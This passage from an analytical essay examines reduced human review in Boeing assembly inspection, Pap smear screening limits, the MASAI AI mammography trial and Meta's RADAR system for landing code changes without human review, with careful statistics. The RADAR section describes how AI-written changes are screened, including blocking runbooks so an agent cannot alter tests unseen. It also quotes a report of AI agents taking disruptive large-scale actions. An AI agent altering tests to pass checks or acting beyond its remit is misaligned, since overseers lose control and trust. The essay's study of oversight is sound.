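Investigators found that the bolts were missing, that nobody had recorded the plug's removal, and that no inspector had checked the closed plug. Boeing's rules still required an inspector to check a reopened plug, and the investigators did not find that Boeing had abolished an inspection that would have caught the mistake. Boeing says it had more inspectors by then than before the cuts, and it was building fewer 737s than in 2018.

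The cuts could still have contributed in two ways. In 2019 two inspectors told Gates that mechanics in some areas could already close up parts of a plane without an inspector taking a final look. If Boeing dropped that final look at the door plug and never restored it, an inspector might have lost the chance to see the empty bolt holes before the wall panels went on. The NTSB does not report that this happened. Staff could also have learned from the cuts to treat complete paperwork as a substitute for looking at the plane. This is plausible, especially since the FAA had objected to the practice in 2021, but nobody has tested it. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's employees about safety but dropped the survey after a seven-week strike, and concluded that it could not tell whether harmful pressure existed on the production line.

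Inexperience is a competing explanation with better evidence, though it is largely Boeing's own account. About 6,000 union members left between 2019 and 2021, and Boeing hired 3,500 machinists in 2023. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Elizabeth Lund, then Boeing's head of quality, saying that with so many newcomers, guidance from experienced colleagues had weakened. Lund also told reporters that someone had opened the plug without the correct paperwork. Boeing (2025) still quotes with approval a manager from the 1940s who said that quality "cannot be inspected into our airplanes", but the company added inspections at nine critical points in assembly after the accident.

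More inspectors would have helped only if one of them had looked at the plug before the panels covered it. Without a record that the plug had been removed, nobody had a reason to send one. NTSB board member Michael Graham doubted that even a proper record on this plane would have prevented a similar accident, because so many of Boeing's other safeguards were weak.

### An inspection that depends on a record

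If an inspector is late for a scheduled check, the job stays open in Boeing's production system and somebody will eventually ask why. But the check on a reopened door plug entered the system only when a worker recorded the removal. Without that record, there was no open job to prompt anyone to ask about the check.

Suppose workers record a share r of removals, and inspectors catch a share d of the badly refitted parts they are sent to check. If failing to record a removal and refitting the part badly are unrelated mistakes, inspectors catch r × d of all badly refitted parts. With r at 95% and d at 90%, that is about 86%. But the mistakes are probably related, since a worker who doesn't know that a removal needs a record is also less likely to know how to refit the part. The table uses invented figures, with workers refitting 1% of parts badly when they record the removal and 20% when they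 don't.

| | Removals | Refitted badly | Caught | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a record | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Without a record | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,050 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Workers still record about 95% of removals and inspectors still catch 90% of the faults they are sent to find, but the overall detection rate is only 45%. Perfect inspectors would raise it to 50%. A manager would see that inspectors had completed all 1,000 inspections the system required.

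A review in January 2024 searched the same system for past failures. It found 62 documented cases of workers opening or removing a door plug since 2018, on 28 planes, and every one had a removal record. But the search could not have found removals that went unrecorded.

Inspecting the planes gave better evidence. After the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to check the door plugs on all planes of the same model, and airlines found all the bolts in place on 169 other planes. The failure was therefore rare, and a final check on one plane in every 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

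Boeing now checks the plugs on every new plane, even if no record shows that anyone opened them. It has also developed a new design that it expected to introduce in 2026. In the new design, the wall panels will not fit unless extra devices are holding the plug in place, and bolts that workers remove will hang from cords in plain view. The design resembles Shingo's dish of springs, which made a forgotten part obvious. Boeing also now lets only staff with extra training create a removal record, which may improve the records but does not help when a worker fails to create one.

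Boeing could also have compared the records in its two computer systems. On the morning of 18 September, the tool for tracking problems recorded that a mechanic was opening the door, but the production system had no removal record. A routine comparison could have revealed the missing record about a day and a half before somebody closed the plug.

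## Cervical smears and mammograms: limits on readers and a trial of AI

The missing bolts in Boeing's door plug were discovered within four months, but a missed sign of cancer can stay hidden for years. A screening service can therefore cut the time its staff spend looking without anyone noticing the harm until much later. American laboratories did this with cervical smears in the 1980s, and nobody measured the effect. In 2021 Swedish researchers began a randomised trial that reduced the reading of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and counted the cancers that screening missed.

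### Paid by the slide

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb on a glass slide. A technician called a cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells, which doctors can treat before they become cancer. A pathologist checks the slides that look abnormal, but the laboratory reports most of the others as negative on the technician's judgment alone. According to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the CDC, the American public health agency, deaths from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70% since the test was introduced.

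In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal described several women harmed by false negative results. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that technicians at some of the laboratories involved read about 200 slides a day or more. A summary by IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists, mentions "laboratory sweatshops" and an estimate that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected. Bogdanich won a Pulitzer Prize for the series in 1988.

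Reading 200 slides in eight hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each. In a later study, technicians working at their normal pace averaged five minutes a slide, even with a machine pointing out suspicious cells.

California already barred laboratories from requiring a technician to read more than 75 slides a day, but technicians could volunteer to read more. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, from 1988, explains that laboratories got around the limit by paying per slide. Other technicians took a second job. The president of their state association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area did so and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. Full-time salaries started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000, and about a fifth of the state's posts were empty, so both technicians and laboratories had reasons to keep the arrangement.

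These reports show that laboratories missed cancers and that some technicians worked very fast, but they don't show how many of the misses came from the speed. Some smears contain no abnormal cells because the doctor's sample missed the diseased spot, and no reader could have found anything on those slides. One laboratory told the Los Angeles Times that when supervisors re-read a tenth of the slides it had classed as normal, 5–6% of those results were wrong. That figure is suspiciously high, because according to the CDC, re-reading generally finds cancer or its definite precursors on less than 1% of negative slides. The laboratory was probably also counting doubtful cells. Without a detection rate from before the volumes rose, nobody could tell how many more cancers were missed because of the extra speed.

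### A ceiling of 100 slides

Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which took effect in 1992. The federal rule prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit applies to the person, so technicians can no longer get around it by volunteering for extra slides. Roberson (2012) quotes a further provision that 100 is an absolute maximum and that laboratories must not use it as a performance target. According to the text on omb.report, a supervisor must also set a limit for each technician, based partly on a review of 10% of the slides the technician called negative, and reassess it at least every six months.

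Birdsong says a limit was clearly needed, but there was no robust data on which to base one. In presentation slides, the FDA (2016), which regulates medical devices, attributes the number chosen to expert consensus. New York State may adopt a lower limit. Its public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a revised standard in August that would allow at most 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each in an eight-hour day.

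Re-reading a random tenth of the negative slides sounds like a safety net, but it catches very little. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, of which 250 are abnormal, and its technicians catch 80% of those. They find 200 and miss 50, and the 50 sit among 9,800 slides marked negative. A random tenth of these contains about five of the misses. If the second reader also catches 80%, the laboratory recovers four, because

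0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8% of the misses.

The overall detection rate rises from 80% to 81.6%. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes the second reader doesn't tend to miss the same slides as the first.

A quick look at every negative slide finds more missed abnormalities than fully re-reading a random 10% of them. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of the quick look and compared the results with older data on full re-reading. The quick look would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as the 10% sample, and 7.9 times as many of the most serious precancers. It would therefore find about half of the abnormal slides that fully re-reading every negative slide would find, and about 80% of the most serious precancers. All Welsh laboratories already used the method when Wales introduced its screening programme in 1999,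 according to *Technological advances*, a review of the programme. The time spent on each slide varied, so the programme standardised the practice, with a recommended time of 60 seconds. At least two Welsh laboratories also planted slides they knew to be abnormal, to test whether the quick look worked.

The table applies these figures to the example, assuming that a full reading takes five minutes and a quick one takes one.

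| Second check of the 9,800 negatives | Hours of work | Misses recovered, out of 50 | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Full re-reading of a random 10% | 82 | 4 | 82% |
| One-minute look at every slide | 163 | 19 | 88% |
| Full re-reading of every slide | 817 | 40 | 96% |

Full re-reading takes about 20 hours for each missed abnormal slide it finds, whether it covers a tenth of the slides or all of them. The quick look takes about nine hours. Only about 9% of the slides that look suspicious at a glance are abnormal, so the quick look also raises many false alarms, and checking the suspicious slides adds time.

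Random re-reading is more useful for measuring the laboratory's detection rate. CDC gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, then finds five more when it re-reads the other 980. Its false-negative rate is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. CDC treats anything above 20% as a possible sign of trouble and 5% as about the best that manual reading can achieve. Like Juran's formula for an inspector's accuracy, this one underestimates errors, because the second reader also misses some. If the second reader catches only 80% of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed, the true rate in CDC's example is about 24%.

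The sample is too small to judge individual technicians, although the rule uses it for that purpose. Two technicians might each read 9,600 slides in six months, of which 2.5% are abnormal. If one catches 80% of the abnormal slides, the 10% review will find about four misses. If the other catches only 70%, the review will find about six on average, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that it finds four or fewer. A supervisor could easily give both the same limit.

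There is little evidence that the law reduced missed cancers. Regulators closed ten laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of the total. Federal contractors who re-read slides at selected laboratories found serious deficiencies at 44% of them in 1989–90 and at 38% in 1995–96, but they chose some laboratories because of complaints, so the decline isn't a reliable trend. There seems to be no national count of missed abnormalities before and after the law.

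CDC also describes a Rhode Island hospital that re-read almost 30,000 slides after a bad inspection and found that its laboratory had read 99.4% of them correctly. But if the 0.6% read incorrectly were all missed abnormalities, and the laboratory had reported 2% of slides as abnormal, it had missed about 23% of the abnormal slides.

### Machines that choose where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas for the technician to examine. If all of them look normal, the technician can call the slide negative. Otherwise the technician has to search the whole slide. The machine came with a new limit of 200 slides a day. A similar device approved in 2008 had a limit of 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

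The evidence for 200 was poor. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, point out that the approval trial had only eight technicians and that none of them had read at the highest reported rates. The trial's analysts got the top average of 230 slides a day by scaling up to eight hours the output of someone who read for about 4.5 hours a day. A rate measured over half a day is a poor guide to a full day if attention declines over time, as it did among Mackworth's volunteers.

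Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of reading speed at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three technicians read at their normal pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally about 15% faster than that. Other staff re-read every slide. The table compares the first and last phases.

| | Normal pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
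| Slides searched in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

(The three technicians' own counts in the last phase add up to 8.6% abnormal, a slightly smaller fall.) The rise in the false-negative rate could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and three people at one laboratory is a small sample. But the technicians' accounts of how they sped up make the result believable. They stopped glancing outside the 22 areas and ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them search the whole slide, and two of them used a timer. In signal detection theory, this is called adopting a stricter criterion. Nobody had given them a quota, but they set one for themselves. They told the researchers that they thought less about the patients. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

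The fastest pace was well within the law. Since 2010 the FDA has counted a slide as half a slide if the technician looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full search follows. The limit is 100. By that count, 118 slides with a fifth searched in full come to about 83. The American Society of Cytopathology has recommended a laboratory average of no more than 70. According to CAP Today, the society reasoned that reading faster cancels out the accuracy gained from the machine.

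A much larger British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), separated the machine's mistakes from the reader's. Staff in Manchester read samples from about 48,000 women both manually and with one of two machines. With a machine, technicians got through 60–80% more slides a day but found 8% fewer cases of serious precancer or cancer. If manual reading catches 80% of cases, reading with a machine catches about 74%, so about a third more cases are missed. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the technician the abnormal cells and the technician had passed them as normal. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against the machines, partly because the cost per case found was almost the same either way.

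One of the two machines could also mark slides as needing no human reading. It did this for 22% of slides, which contained only 3.1% of the disease that the trial detected. Kitchener and colleagues considered this option very reliable. Relative to the work saved, though, it was only moderately better than guided reading, which lost 8% of the disease while cutting reading time by roughly 40%.

Newer AI systems may let readers work much faster. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, a 2025 study of 485 smears, one pathologist averaged 137 seconds per smear with a microscope and 44 seconds with AI. The pathologist reported abnormal gland cells about as often as the original diagnoses had. More than a third of the smears had such cells, so the study can't show how well a pathologist working at that speed would detect them when nearly every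 slide is normal.

### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every one of these mammograms, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10.

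The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, each woman's mammogram had an average of 1.12 readings instead of two, so about 88% of the mammograms had one reader and 12% had two.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. In each group, about 1.5% of healthy women had a false positive, meaning they were recalled for more tests that found no cancer. A false positive in screening is equivalent to a false rejection in industrial quality control.

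*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, suggests why removing the second reader did so little damage. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found. If the Swedish figures were similar, only about 13% of the cancers detectable by screening were in mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. Even if a lone radiologist missed a fifth of these, the loss would be under 3% of the total. The AI's help with the rest could easily have made up for that loss.

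The split also changes how common cancer is in each group of images. With five cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 28 of the top-scoring mammograms would contain a cancer that screening can find, and about one in 1,400 of the others. As in the baggage experiments, a radiologist who expects to find nothing in a low-scoring image may well look less carefully. The trial's design limits the harm from this because so few cancers are in that group.

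### Interval cancers as a count of escapes

Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer were missed. Women whose mammograms look normal get no further tests, so a missed cancer is usually found only when it causes symptoms. A cancer diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is called an interval cancer. These make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and they tend to be aggressive.

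Interval cancers are an imperfect count of escapes because some were not visible at the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of them and nothing suspicious in the other 69%. But random assignment should have given both groups in MASAI about the same number of invisible cancers, so a large increase in missed cancers would still show up in the comparison.

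Counting interval cancers takes a long time. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* more than three years after the last woman had joined the trial.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
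| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (over 2 cm or advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly rules out an increase that large. The data are still compatible with an 18% increase, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women, and with a large decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but that is a difference of 11 cases, which could easily be chance.

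The improvement in the detection rate is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the additional cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, rather than from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had not changed the number of interval cancers, the rate would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused trouble. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but only longer follow-up can settle this.

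MASAI is nonetheless far better evidence about reduced human review than anything from the smear laboratories or Boeing. The researchers wrote down the rule for removing a reader, assigned women at random, and waited for the escapes to appear. They tested AI and reduced reading together, so the results don't show that one reader without AI is as good as two. The trial also took place in one country, with experienced breast radiologists and one AI system. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 94% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87% with the older version, but to no more of the interval cancers. A hospital that installs the new version will therefore be using a somewhat different rule from the one in the trial.

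### Readers' skill and the spread of single reading

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening and that more are likely to follow. Jessie Gommers, quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, said that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists, who could then concentrate on other clinical work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists plus AI did better than the usual method. This approach uses AI to find cancers rather than to save labour. MASAI offers no direct evidence on screening without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist was involved in every woman's screening.

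The radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without AI, but skills can fade, and the trial's results don't show how well they would later read without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence of AI's benefits for this kind of visual work is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. If the doctors' skills did decline, a person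 who reviews with AI's help becomes a weaker safeguard when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

Regions that switch to single reading will also find it hard to notice if their results get worse. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, a region that screens 50,000 women would expect about 88 interval cancers before the next round, and chance typically moves that number by about nine in either direction. A 20% increase would add about 18, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and the region would need about two years to see it. Adding mammograms with known cancers to the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did, would reveal a drop in the readers' detection rate much sooner.

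## Meta: landing code changes that no person has reviewed

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but Meta lets some code changes take effect without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe the system that decides which changes qualify, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They report that these changes cause far fewer incidents than the rest. But RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, so its results are much harder to interpret than those of a randomised trial.

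### More code than colleagues can read

A code change, which Meta's engineers call a diff, is a proposed edit to a program. It lands when it joins the shared code, normally after a colleague has read it. Over one year, the average change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the paper does not give the amount, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

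Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that Meta executives planned in January for AI to take over much of the daily work, and explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. The company laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off planning for a second round. Engineers review each other's code, so cuts like these reduce the number of reviewers.

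One source of the extra changes is RACER, an AI agent for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. Engineers write reusable instructions, called a runbook, and RACER makes the same kind of edit in many places. At the time of the study, it was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes landed without revision by a person.

### Predicting which changes will cause incidents

Meta first developed the Diff Risk Score, a central part of RADAR, for a different purpose. The company used to freeze parts of its code during busy periods such as Black Friday, because traffic was high and few engineers were on duty to fix anything that broke. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models that let the safer changes through by scoring how likely each change is to cause a production incident, a severe fault that affects users.

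Abreu and colleagues trained the models on past changes and tested them on 181,052 later ones from one part of the company. Of these later changes, 305 (about 0.17%) had caused an incident. The best model was a language model trained on earlier changes and their outcomes. It read each change's title, test plan and code. The table shows how well it separated risky changes from safe ones. The last column is calculated from the first two.

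| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Share of incidents they caused | Incident rate of flagged changes compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 6.7 times as high |
| 10% | 42.3% | 6.6 times as high |
| 50% | 88.5% | 7.7 times as high |

Flagging 10% of changes at random would catch only 10% of incidents. The test is also more reliable than those in most research on predicting software faults, because experts at Meta trace each incident to its cause, while most researchers have to guess from later repairs which change was to blame.

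Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on Meta's services. Amazon's video service has tried something similar. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) finds useful signs of risk in the edited code alone, without information about its author.

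### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. The risk limits in the table are percentiles, so at a limit of 20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify.

| Source of the change | Usual risk limit | Does an AI reviewer read it? | Condition on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | None | No | Prior approval of the program |
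| Program that uses a language model | 20 | Yes | Prior approval of the program's set-up |
| RACER runbook | 20, or 50 for trusted runbooks | Yes | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap |
| Person | 5 | Yes | Suitable role, experience and on-call duties |

RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under American financial reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews, regardless of who or what wrote it. It also excludes people's changes that are unfinished, that a reviewer has already rejected, or that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that an AI agent cannot alter tests without a person seeing the change.

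The next step is the risk score. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limit, and one has set it so loosely for automated changes that the score has practically no effect there. If Meta recalculates percentiles as new changes arrive, a percentile limit will also let the same share of changes through this step even if AI agents make the whole mix riskier. For example, half of all changes will always fall below the 50th percentile.

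A language model then reads the change itself and looks for signs of safety or risk. Safe changes include formatting, comments, added tests and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. The model approves a change only if every part of it falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. The model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes rated 8 or higher turn out to be faulty.

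The last step is deterministic validation, a set of fixed-rule checks that should always give the same result for the same code. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set time before landing, and a person can still reject them during the wait.

Each RACER runbook also has a daily cap, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if its instructions are faulty. Over the previous 60 days, it must have landed a minimum number of changes and caused no production incidents, with few reverts (landed changes that engineers later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers. These 60-day requirements resemble the American military's rules for relaxing inspection of suppliers with a good record.

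Adams and colleagues do not state the minimum, although the value of a clean record depends on it. By the rule of three, a runbook needs about 1,800 landed changes without an incident to show that its incident rate is below 0.17%, the ordinary rate in the 2023 data. A runbook with a cap of 2,000 a day could land that many in a day. One with a cap of 10 a day can land at most 600 in 60 days, so its incident rate could be as high as 0.5% even if none of them caused an incident. The count of human rejections also becomes less informative once people stop reading most of a runbook's changes.

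### Deferred review and no review

RADAR has two levels of approval for changes that people write. The first, RADAR Verification, lets the author land the change immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it receives the second, RADAR Approval, which waives the later reading too. Authors can always choose to wait for an ordinary review instead.

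A change takes effect before its deferred review, so the review cannot prevent incidents in between. It can still find faults that would cause trouble later, and it lets Meta measure what the automated checks miss. But the review could become nominal, because a colleague who sees that the change has run for two days without trouble has little reason to look closely. Adams and colleagues do not report how many changes landed with each kind of approval, or what the deferred reviews found.

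### Half a million reviews

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. After Meta relaxed a risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the limit increased automation without making the results less safe. Their published figures can't confirm this, because they include no approval rate from before the change and only one incident rate for the whole period. Changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles have higher risk scores than those below, and a rise in incidents among them could easily go unnoticed in the overall rate.

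The two safety figures also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of those presumably landed after a person reviewed them, and others never landed. If all the incidents and reverts came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times the reported rates. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half.

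Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be right as written, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets it as 3.3 times as fast, which is a reduction of about 70%. If it instead means that human review took 330% longer than RADAR, the reduction is about 77%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Simple changes are also quicker for people to review, which may explain part of both differences.

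### What sorting alone would produce

RADAR sends the riskier changes to people, so the changes it lands without human review would have a much lower incident rate than the human-reviewed ones even if its automated checks found no faults at all. The low rate therefore doesn't by itself show that these changes are safe without human review, let alone that the checks work better than people.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If people review 100,000 changes in the same way and 170 cause incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes cause 102 of these, a rate of 1.02%. The other 90,000 cause 68, a rate of about 0.076%. The flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the unflagged ones, even though both groups got the same review.

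Suppose the company stops reviewing the 90,000 safer changes, and the incidents they cause double from 68 to 136. Their incident rate is 0.15%, still almost seven times lower than that of the changes people review. A report that compared the two groups would make the new policy look like a success, even though total incidents had risen from 170 to 238.

Sorting by risk score may not explain the whole factor of 50. In the 2024 test, the riskier half of changes had 7.7 times the incident rate of the safer half. The score has probably improved since then, and RADAR also favours changes such as comments and formatting, which can hardly break anything. The AI reviewer presumably catches some faults too. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from choosing harmless changes and how much from catching harmful ones.

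The difference between the two safety figures is consistent with sorting playing an important role, because Meta trained the score to predict incidents, and the gap is far larger for incidents than for reverts. Other explanations are possible. For example, engineers may revert harmless changes as a precaution. The paper's statistical tests can't settle which explanation is right, because they only show that gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

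### How much a reviewer could have prevented

Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the comparison is not a causal estimate, that RADAR's changes may differ from others in ways they did not measure, and that some harmful changes never lead to a recorded incident or a revert. They still treat the results as a sign that wider automation has not made Meta's software less safe.

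A footnote contains a better argument. Experts at Meta examined every incident among RADAR's changes, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Many of the changes had no human reviewer, so this probably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. That would be direct evidence about the value of the missing reviews, and it would not depend on a comparison with riskier changes.

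The footnote does not explain how the experts decided, or whether anyone outside the project checked their judgment. People who know how a fault turned out usually find it more obvious than it was, which would have made the experts more likely to think a reviewer would catch it. Loyalty to the project could have made them less likely to think so. The paper also does not give the number of incidents. If other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that rate is about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes. Even if the experts were right about all 18, reviewers might catch as many as about 15% of such incidents in the long run, at 95% confidence.

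The number of incidents is more useful than the comparison with other changes, because human review can't prevent more incidents than happen. If all 18 came from the changes that RADAR landed, there was about one for every 18,000 changes. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Preventing one incident would then take at least 3,000 hours of review and cost about $300,000, or twice as much if reviewers caught only half the faults. The research on rare targets suggests that they would catch fewer than half. Dropping the reviews may therefore be sensible under Deming's rule, unless an average incident costs Meta much more than this. The estimate depends heavily on the 2023 rate, and it leaves out other benefits of review, such as keeping code easy to maintain and spreading knowledge of it. Adams and colleagues think the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable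 for now but may become more serious as automation expands.

Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives the kind of count that Meta's paper lacks. The company, which hosts websites, let 671 low-risk changes skip review and reverted none. Review could not have improved on zero reverts, so it doesn't matter that these changes were safer than average. The main limitation is the small sample. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate could be as high as 0.6%. Some faults also may not have led to a revert.

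Company-wide figures from Meta are less reassuring, although they don't isolate RADAR's effect. TechSpot, summarising the Reuters investigation, reports that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, new or upgraded features for users by 36%, and major technical and security incidents by 40%. If the changes and incidents cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half. But users are affected by the total number of incidents, which rose. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* quotes an internal post from April about unchecked AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". A score that Meta trained mostly on people's mistakes might not rate such actions as risky.

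### A randomised test

Meta could measure what human review adds by choosing at random whether a change that RADAR has approved lands immediately or goes to a human reviewer first. Both groups would contain the same mix of changes, so any difference in later incidents, reverts or repairs would come from the review. The reviewers should not know that RADAR has approved the changes, or they might just agree with it. Meta would also have to prevent reviewers who find a faulty runbook from stopping it for both groups, because the unreviewed group would then benefit from the review too, which would hide part of its effect.

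The company already runs trials like this on its riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly split 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups. The first group got ordinary review, while the second got an additional reviewer and a warning to code authors who tried to land a change without that reviewer's approval. In the second group, code authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk limit. The time from publishing to landing rose by only 0.45%.

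Paraspatki and colleagues did not report data on incidents, and they acknowledge that comments and lower risk scores may not lead to fewer incidents. Their trial was probably large enough to test this. Based on the 2023 figures, about 70 of the roughly 8,000 changes in the ordinary group would have caused an incident, so the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a drop by half.

A trial of RADAR's changes would have to be far larger because they so rarely cause incidents. At one incident per 18,000 changes, Meta would need about 860,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 140,000 hours, or about a year's work for 70 people. Reverts are more common, so a trial that measured them could be smaller. If engineers revert 0.5% of RADAR's changes, about 9,400 changes in each group would be enough to detect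 a fall by half, and RADAR approves more than that many in two busy days.

Meta could also use records it may already have to measure the effect of human review near the risk limit. With a limit of 50, a change at the 51st percentile of risk has to go to a person and one at the 49th does not, although their risk is nearly the same. Meta could compare many such pairs in which the AI reviewer would have approved both changes. To measure detection rates directly, Meta could recreate faults from past incidents and submit them to both RADAR and human reviewers, while blocking them from landing.

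### Automatic approval in open-source code

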